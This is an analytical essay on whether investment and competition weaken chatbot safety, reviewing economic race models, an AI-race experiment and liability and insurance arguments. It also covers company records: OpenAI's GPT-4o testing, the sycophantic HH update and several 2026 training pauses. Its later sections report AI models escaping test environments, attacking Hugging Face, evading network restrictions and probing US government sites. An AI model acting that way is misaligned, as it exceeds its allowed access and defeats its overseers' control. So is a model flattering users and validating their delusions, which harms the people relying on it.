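Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. Gan measures the benefit of delay as a cut in cumulative hazard, a running total of danger that isn't quite a probability. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month's delay if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.0025, while a racing lab requires a cut of about 0.083. Of that 0.083, impatience for future profits accounts for 0.0025, ignoring the rivals' losses adds 0.005, and the prize adds the remaining 0.075.

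The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50% research share is also an assumption. Impatience and ignored losses could not make the labs race at the assumed speed, so Gan set the pull of the prize at whatever strength would. This makes the prize look overwhelmingly important, but the model can't show that real firms race because of it. If their managers hurried because they thought a disaster unlikely, Gan's procedure would still lead to the conclusion that the prize caused their haste.

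Even within the model, the importance of the prize depends on the order in which the prize and the ignored losses (the externality) are removed. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. When Gan lowers the risk of racing from 75% to 25%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%, so the ignored losses matter more than the prize when the two orders are averaged. Below a risk of about 11.8%, no prize is strong enough to reproduce the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 5% to 10%, although those estimates did not assume a race at full speed.

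In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power makes the labs race faster, so risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety share lowers risk to 4%. A larger safety share therefore reduces risk less than it seems to if it also makes a company feel able to move faster. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race.

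The other result is that if one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety benefit it would get if the rule bound everyone. This partly supports Bernstein's view that no chatbot company can solve the problem by itself, though the benefit of acting alone is well above zero.

The model leaves out most of the business side of a chatbot company. In it, serving customers uses computing power but earns the labs nothing, and the supply of computing power doubles every six months regardless of investment. Gan's figure of 69 months applies to a hypothetical race among research labs and is not an estimate of how long ChatGPT or Character.AI should have waited.

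### More rivals, more money, less trust

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to modeling the effect of investment, because the firms in its model must divide limited resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives.

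Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower that risk, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Firms in markets below that size can expect to gain from achieving AGI, while firms in larger markets race even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

Firms may compete to build AGI even when the expected payoff from winning is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rival, that doom gives each firm a payoff of −150, and that the chance of doom is 50%. The winner can expect −25 and the loser −75. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would still rather win than lose, because a firm that withdraws alone gives up any chance of the profits and remains exposed to its rival's mistakes.

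In this model, critics' claim that investment makes AI dangerous holds only on one side of the critical market size. Mergers between firms can sometimes improve safety, so the goal of safer AI may conflict with the goal of less powerful companies.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why rivals who would all like to stop might keep going. They begin with remarks from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it, though Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one. In the paper's model, each of two firms advances a technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm earns more when it is ahead, and the risk of disaster continues until both have stopped.

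If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition advances the technology only to a limited extent. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, firms competing for market share take the technology about 1.9 to 3.4 times as far as they would if they always split the market evenly. The outcome can be much worse if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then loses ground while its unaware rival continues, so the risk of disaster remains. Stopping may become so unattractive that neither firm ever does, which makes disaster certain. Distrust has a similar effect, since a firm gains little by stopping if it believes its rival never will.

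Chatbot companies can see each other's launches but not their tests, so a rival that cuts a month of safety testing may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, and perhaps even after that. Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning suggests that outside inspection could help by giving a careful company some assurance that its competitors are being careful too. But faster detection doesn't always help in their model, because it also tempts each firm to wait until the other has stopped.

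Another model from the same two economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms pause and resume while safety improves. According to Gan's summary, an endless race is possible when risk is low but not when it is high. Risk depends on how far the best technology exceeds the level that is currently safe, so it can persist during a pause. Similarly, delaying a flawed chatbot's next version would not protect the people already using it.

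### What carries over to harm to users

Two parts of the reasoning apply to ordinary chatbot harms. A company can gain by getting ahead of its rivals, and other people suffer some of the harm when it rushes. Armstrong's winning rule also works for companion apps if c stands for a chatbot's appeal and s for the restrictions on what it will do. For example, an app that stops romantic role-play with teenagers might lose them to one that allows it.

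In the catastrophe models, a reckless firm destroys itself, which gives it some reason for caution even without any laws. A chatbot company can survive a user's death, and its rivals may lose nothing, so its own losses restrain it less unless courts, regulators or customers add to them. But harms to users happen one at a time, so a company can learn from the first cases and fix its product, which it could not do after a world-ending disaster.

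In race models, the main drawback of safety is also the time it takes, but many chatbot safeguards have a different drawback for companies. A reminder to take a break may be quick to build, but it shortens conversations. A company in no hurry could still leave it out to keep people chatting, so slowing the race would not fix this problem.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a choice closer to a chatbot launch, in which two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it for another period. An early release wins a larger share of the market and shows everyone whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it but pays for only part of the harm it has already caused.

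Competition can lead firms to release products too early or to hold back too much. When testing works well, the firms would do better together by waiting, but each may release early for fear of arriving second. This is more likely when their products share the same technology, because a firm whose own product is safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, and can't count on the rival failing. When testing works badly, each may wait for the other to discover the dangers, so fewer products come out than would be best for the two together. Sometimes early release and waiting are both possible outcomes, and firms release early only because they expect others to. Choi and his co-authors call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

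Their analysis also gives a liability rule for a single firm. The firm's interests match society's when the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the total benefit it keeps as profit. For example, if customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. If it paid for all of the harm while keeping only a third of the benefit, it would be too cautious. With two firms this rule isn't enough, because each still wants to enter the market first, and Choi and his co-authors think direct regulation may then be justified.

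The assumption that releasing a product reveals its dangers is doubtful for chatbots. It fits faults that appear quickly, such as sexual replies to a child, but dependence may take months to develop and look like satisfaction in the meantime. A company could therefore observe millions of conversations and conclude that its product was doing well.

### An experiment with 338 people

Models show what sensible rivals would do under given rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play an idealised AI race for small sums of money. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

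In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

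Players who made Unsafe moves risked losing everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The risk was the share of their moves that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them makes a single Unsafe move, that player wins by half a step and takes the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing it, for an expected 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie again but expect only about 7 units each. In the group with the 10% maximum, they would expect 61 each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

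Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people facing the 90% maximum to play Safe more often than those facing 60%, and they expected a person's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their willingness to gamble made no clear difference.

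The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may not explain this, because the groups also differed in other ways, including nationality. About 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the risk groups were no longer statistically significant.

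In an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not committed to in advance, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move (a coefficient of 0.607). For a player with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe, that means a chance of about 65%. The estimate applies to players who had just played Safe and whose position in the race was about average.

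That figure is an association and may exaggerate the influence of the rival's move. Some pairs may have been more reckless throughout, in which case one player's Unsafe moves would tend to follow the other's even if neither player influenced the other. The type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered allows for differences between pairs. It gives a smaller coefficient of 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

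The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of four strategies that reproduces the general pattern, but they chose those strategies after seeing how people had played, so the match isn't an independent test.

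The experiment can't show whether competition itself made people act less safely, because no participants played alone for comparison. Players also bore the risks they took, whereas a chatbot company's worst mistakes mainly harm users. People might be more or less careful with a stranger's safety than with their own £2. Nobody received investment or had to meet an investor's target, so the experiment offers no direct evidence on whether investment weakens safeguards.

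A follow-up could test that fairly cheaply by giving some players extra money at the start, giving others the same money with a demand for fast progress, and making a third person pay for any accident. If the demand increased Unsafe moves and the money alone did not, that would suggest that the terms of investment matter more than the amount.

### When competition improves safety

Economists who study accidents often expect competition to improve safety, at least when the victim is the customer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews this work. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the answer, but the review includes findings both for and against insurance.

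If buyers know that a product is dangerous, they pay less for it or go elsewhere, so the seller loses money by being careless. Liability adds to that loss when victims win in court, and buyers can rely on a seller's reputation when they can't check the facts themselves. Companies with very similar products may even spend too much on safety to win each other's customers. This is nearly the reverse of Armstrong's race, where precautions slow a team down instead of attracting buyers.

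The favorable result depends on buyers being able to judge safety. Trout reports that the less buyers can see, the further care tends to fall below the ideal level. Reputation also works less well as competition increases. Because safety research costs about the same regardless of how many people use the product, a company with a small market share has less reason to pay for it.

Trout classes a minor harm from a chatbot's faulty advice as a product accident, the type for which market pressure works best. Other chatbot harms fit this type less well. The table gives a rough judgement of how much evidence a customer or a court has.

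| Harm | Can the user judge the danger beforehand? | Can others trace the harm afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a company's customer service | Often, by testing the chatbot on past cases | Usually |
| Bad legal or medical advice | Seldom, since the user lacks the expertise | Often, if the conversation survives |
| Encouraging suicide | Hardly ever | The words, yes; their part in the death is harder to prove |
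| Emotional dependence | Hardly, because it can feel like friendship | With difficulty |
| Sexualised images of someone else | The victim isn't the user and has no choice | Often, once someone shares the image |

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* deals with businesses that lose money when their chatbots mislead customers. These businesses can compare suppliers and demand refunds, so competition may well improve the chatbots they buy. People who use a chatbot for advice are in a weaker position, though they can show a court a record of the conversation.

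Customer choice may worsen emotional dependence, since a lonely user may prefer the chatbot with the fewest limits. Even perfect information would not fully solve this problem if the user still wanted the product. For sexualised images, the pressure on companies has to come mostly from liability, because the victim is not a customer and has no subscription to cancel.

A company partly controls how easily harm can be traced to its chatbot, because it decides how long to keep conversations and whether to let researchers study them. Keeping less data protects users' privacy but makes the company's mistakes harder to prove. A rule that gave injured users access to their own records could strengthen liability without regulating how companies design their chatbots.

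Trout also discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric of firms close to bankruptcy. In the model, firms that mainly fear going bankrupt from low profits take too little care, while those that mainly fear a ruinous lawsuit may take too much. The model was about pollution, where precautions don't attract customers. But Trout cites studies of real businesses, including airlines, in which financial trouble was associated with less safe products or more workplace injuries.

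If chatbot companies behave similarly, the dangerous ones are those short of money, and investment could improve safety by relieving the shortage. It could also reduce safety if the company then takes on commitments like Anthropic's computing purchases. To predict the effect of a funding round, researchers would need to know the company's debts and obligations as well as the amount it raised.

Insurance is one way to give companies a reason to prevent harm before anyone sues. A small companion app company that couldn't pay a large court award has little to fear from one, since it can lose only what it owns. An insurer would charge the company every year for the expected cost of accidents, and could charge less if the company tested its product properly. The law would have to require this insurance, because such a company has no reason to buy it voluntarily.

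Insurance may also make a company careless, because the company no longer pays for its accidents. Insurers can counter this only if they can tell good safeguards from bad ones. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes and less with everyday product accidents, where customers and courts already apply some pressure. For ordinary products, one of its clearer uses is informing buyers. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that publishes crash ratings, and an insurer that would have to pay for a chatbot's failures would have a similar reason to test it thoroughly.

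## What companies did when speed and safety conflicted

Staff accounts and company documents can sometimes show whether pressure changed a particular decision, which budgets and race models can't. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to present its newest Gemini models. GPT-4o could handle speech and images as well as text, and it later became ChatGPT's default model. Two months after the release, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of the model into one week.

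### One week of testing

The Post's story, reprinted in the Sun Journal, relies on three anonymous sources. They said some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to hurry through a new testing procedure to meet the launch date the company's leaders had set for GPT-4o. The procedure tests for catastrophic abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party. Employees complained about the schedule, though they expected the model to pass.

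OpenAI disputes part of this. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process" but admitted that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. A member of the testing team told the Post that one week was enough to complete the tests, and that the team had rehearsed them and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. But he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking the whole process.

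Both sides therefore agree that testing had to fit around the launch date, but they disagree about whether the tests suffered. The fallback counts in OpenAI's favour because it let the company keep its date and still hold back the newest version. But it doesn't fully answer the worry about time. The team had to warn the advisory group that reads the results that there would be little time to analyse them, and people can complete every test on a list without having time to think about an odd result.

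The claim that Google's event set the date comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm Edelson PC filed for the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but that the chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to the day before Google's event and personally overruled staff who wanted longer to search for faults. The complaint relies on press reports for the single week of tests, so it isn't a second independent source for that. The two dates fit the allegation, but a company might also choose the day before a rival's event to get more attention for a product that was ready anyway.

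The complaint also accuses ten investors of pressing OpenAI to release GPT-4o early, even though they knew this would cut the tests short. It calls them "John Does" because the plaintiffs can't yet identify them. No other source on the launch accuses investors so directly, and the complaint cites no message or meeting to support the accusation.

The hurried tests are also hard to connect with harm to ordinary users. They concerned dangers that could injure many people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so another month of them would probably have revealed little about how GPT-4o treats a despairing teenager over thousands of messages. Another part of the complaint offers a likelier explanation. It infers from figures OpenAI published in 2025 that the company had first tested GPT-4o with single questions, and that the model scored 100% on those about self-harm instructions. In conversations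 with several exchanges, the score fell to 73.5%. If the inference is right, the type of test was a bigger problem than the time allowed for it.

Five days before the launch, OpenAI had also replaced its guidelines for ChatGPT's behaviour. In the 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told the chatbot to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In the new ones, called the Model Spec, it told the chatbot to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give them crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care, but still told the chatbot not to encourage or enable self-harm.

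The plaintiffs see these documented changes as a decision to put engagement before safety, but OpenAI's motive isn't on record. They also say the old guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, which goes further than the passage they quote. A flat refusal may be a bad answer to someone who has just admitted wanting to die, so OpenAI could have told the chatbot to continue the conversation out of concern for users, to keep them chatting, or both. Internal messages from the time would help establish its motive.

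### The update called HH

The evidence about an April 2025 ChatGPT update is much better. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

By then OpenAI was paying close attention to engagement metrics, which measure how often or how long people use a product. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023. Some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. Two years later, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

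Engineers made many slightly different versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing how those users behaved. The version that staff called HH did best. Users preferred its replies and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily.

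HH still had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check, and one member said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April.

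After OpenAI updated ChatGPT, users immediately complained that it was telling them they were geniuses. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's own account agrees with the reporting on the main decision. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company weighed good test scores and a favourable A/B test against its expert testers' unease. OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and now says this was "the wrong call". It thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to cause the flattery. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A shorter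 post from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees who spoke to the Times described a whole Slack channel about sycophancy. Both could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because overruling a specific warning from colleagues is harder to excuse than overruling a vague feeling.

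In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its own guidelines for ChatGPT prohibited sycophancy, a researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. This is good evidence that safeguards lagged, but weaker evidence that investment made them lag. A company can also fail to test for a problem because it doesn't expect the problem to matter, and OpenAI says that personal advice was not a primary focus at the time.

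But some of OpenAI's staff had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020 Replika was building companion chatbots on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model responded to questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. It had already taken a large investment from Microsoft by then, but that didn't stop it from restricting how its models were used.

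A/B tests can also favour engagement simply because changes in common behaviour are easier to detect statistically than changes in rare harms. Suppose a company gives 10,000 people the old version of a chatbot and another 10,000 the new one, and the share who return daily rises from 50% to 52%. Chance would seldom produce that difference of 200 people. Suppose the new version also makes signs of psychosis or mania 50% more common. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs, so we would expect about 7 people with them in the first group and 10 or 11 in the second, which could easily happen by chance. Managers who trusted this test would miss the harm even if nobody were pressing them to grow. In spring 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for psychological distress, so it would not have counted those people at all.

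OpenAI withdrew HH quickly but went back only one version. The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. This was arguably a clearer case of accepting a known risk than the release of HH, because the company now knew about the flattery when it chose the version. The motive may not have been purely commercial, since users also benefit from better mathematics.

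OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when an A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, let volunteers try updates early. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, written by four former US government technologists, observed that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

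### The safer model and "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It flattered users less and pushed back against delusional ideas, and outside experts judged it safer than GPT-4o. The Raine family sued later that month, so their lawsuit can't have prompted the new model, although it may have hastened some later protections, such as alerts to parents. OpenAI also began encouraging people to take breaks during long sessions, which suggests it wasn't trying only to maximise time in the app.

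Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told the Times that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

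OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in the spring, and by the autumn the number had risen 60% to 800 million. After that growth, the target of 5% more daily users by December was either an easy goal or a sign that growth had slowed. If the reporting is accurate, Turley, the head of the product, thought the safer model appealed less to users. That is a different problem from testing delaying a launch, and giving the safety team another month would not have solved it.

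Also in October, Altman said OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental-health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users got a choice of personalities, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, reversing the rule it had made after the Replika dispute. These decisions are consistent with OpenAI fearing that a safer design would drive users away, but they don't prove that it removed any particular protection to reach the 5%. It was also preparing age checks and a more restrictive model for teenagers.

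OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to take up more of people's lives even before the memo. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction, among other things. Such a plan gives a company a commercial reason to make its chatbot warmer even when no rival is about to launch a product.

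### Meta's rules and other records

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, about what the company's chatbots could say. The document allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said those passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters also reported, citing two people, that Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

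Several departments saw the rule and approved it, so a lack of testing time does not explain it. If the account of Zuckerberg's complaint is right, the pressure was to make the chatbots more appealing, much as it was in Turley's message.

Evidence that safety testing has become shorter across the industry is limited. The Georgetown brief cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it gave to safety tests. The brief adds that OpenAI launched two products that year, Deep Research and GPT-4.1, before publishing their safety reports. These examples all come from one company, and a late report doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor.

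That same April, OpenAI revised its rules for catastrophic risks. It stopped treating mass manipulation as a danger to check for before release, according to the Georgetown brief. Under a new clause quoted by AI News, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" after rigorously confirming the facts. This policy resembles Armstrong's race model, though the clause does not mention investors.

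The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives with concerns about the security of the company's tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

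*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, adds the two employees' claim that OpenAI introduced no further safeguards after their warning. It also includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said the company takes every safety report seriously but needs to improve faster.

These emails come close to supporting the critics' causal claim, because they show managers putting a release date ahead of a safeguard. But they mainly concern containing models during testing, not how a chatbot talks to people. Ordinary users also faced some danger, since outside researchers found flaws that exposed ChatGPT conversations.

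The problem may also be older than the investment boom. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Later investment can't have caused those early lapses, though it may have given managers less reason to slow down and fix them.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and reported great cost and delays to its research.

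OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, or about $20 million for every $100 million, although this varies between tasks. A count of safety staff would not include this spending.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including its head of ethics and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who had led work on protecting vulnerable ChatGPT users. Helen Toner, a former board member, considered the pause a positive sign and argued that labs should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of delaying for a fixed period.

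The next pause came in September. On the 20th, an AI agent in a test environment got around OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot outside that environment. The company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models, but ChatGPT and the service it sells to developers continued as normal.

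*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause, its second since July, hours after admitting that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down, so it is hard to know how voluntary the pause was. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

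On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). 杨 identifies the model as GPT-6.1. The halt affected customers more directly than the training pauses because it kept a model from them.

The next day OpenAI introduced other products, including a personal assistant. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that Altman said the company would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. The delay may have spared OpenAI some scrutiny from stock-market investors, but it still had to persuade private investors to fund it.

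Some of the changes lasted beyond the pause. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. In November the company said it would require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Reviewers would look at a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for the next step. These rules could eventually protect chatbot users, but only if the reviewers ask about emotional dependence as well as hacking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives them little reason to ask about dependence, since it covers catastrophic risks under American law and "systemic" risks under European law.

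After its models broke out of test environments during the summer, Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to the same Beijing newspaper. That was a real sacrifice for a company competing to sell new products. But in February 2026 it had dropped its commitments to pause development even if its competitors did not. Gan's result for a laboratory that slows down alone suggests why such a promise is hard to keep.

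Moonshot, a Chinese developer, accepted a loss of performance that outsiders can measure. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up just part of the improvement. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Once people have downloaded the weights, a developer can't withdraw the model as OpenAI withdrew HH, so it has to remove dangerous abilities before release.

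Both large American laboratories have also agreed to outside inspection. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside evaluators, keeping the right to redact confidential information and request delays in publication. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, this kind of inspection could reassure rivals.

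### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to adopt internal safety controls, hire independent auditors to check them and set up board committees to review the findings. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball found no announced mechanism to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

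The text was only a page long and initially gave no dates. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors and form internal monitoring teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract.

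Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. They also report that Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, viewed the Accord more favourably, saying it balances regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. A promise without a penalty does little to correct that externality. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

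For chatbot users, the Accord's subject is a bigger limitation than its lack of penalties. It covers the abilities of the most advanced models and how to prevent them from hacking other systems. Duball noticed that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, off his list of agencies that could deal with misuse. As the table shows, little of the restraint in 2026 concerned how chatbots talk to people.

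| Decision | What it affected | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws HH, April 2025 | ChatGPT, already in use | Flattery and delusions |
| OpenAI makes GPT-5 the default, August 2025 | ChatGPT, already in use | Delusions and users in crisis |
| OpenAI pauses training twice, between July and September 2026 | Models in development | Hacking and escape from test environments |
| OpenAI halts the GPT-6.1 rollout, September 2026 | A model nearing wider release | Unspecified safety concerns |
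| Moonshot removes cyberattack material, October 2026 | A released model | Misuse for hacking |
| Six companies sign the Accord, September 2026 | The most advanced models | Hacking and loss of control |

One possible reason is that a hacking incident gets the attention of governments and other companies within days, while dependence builds up slowly in private. Another is that 2026 may have been an unusually bad year for escaped models. In either case, a pause in training does not help people who are using existing chatbots.

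### Investors, rivals or users

Most of this evidence is about OpenAI, but that doesn't mean it behaved worst. Many of its former employees are willing to talk, it publishes long explanations of its mistakes, and reporters follow it closely. Small companion apps have hardly any of these sources of evidence. The lack of evidence about them could mean that they never had such conflicts, or that nobody was responsible for safety and so nobody objected.

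The people who provide the evidence also choose what to include. Some of the employees in the Times investigation spoke with OpenAI's approval and had worked on making ChatGPT safer, while others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Lawyers for a bereaved family look for the most damaging documents. In its posts about HH, OpenAI explains the faulty training signals in detail but doesn't mention the daily return rate that employees described, only "usage patterns" as one of the things an A/B test measures. Launches that managers quietly postpone after a bad test usually go unreported, so the known cases probably make companies look more reckless than they normally are.

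The source of the pressure is even harder to identify. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI chose the GPT-4o launch date because of a rival's event. OpenAI released HH because users approved of it, and Turley's message cited competition. The executives who wanted faster tests in 2026 referred to a release date, but the reporting doesn't explain who needed it. Investors appear mainly in the Raine complaint, as unidentified defendants, and in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's own explanation that OpenAI had to justify its valuation and raise billions more.

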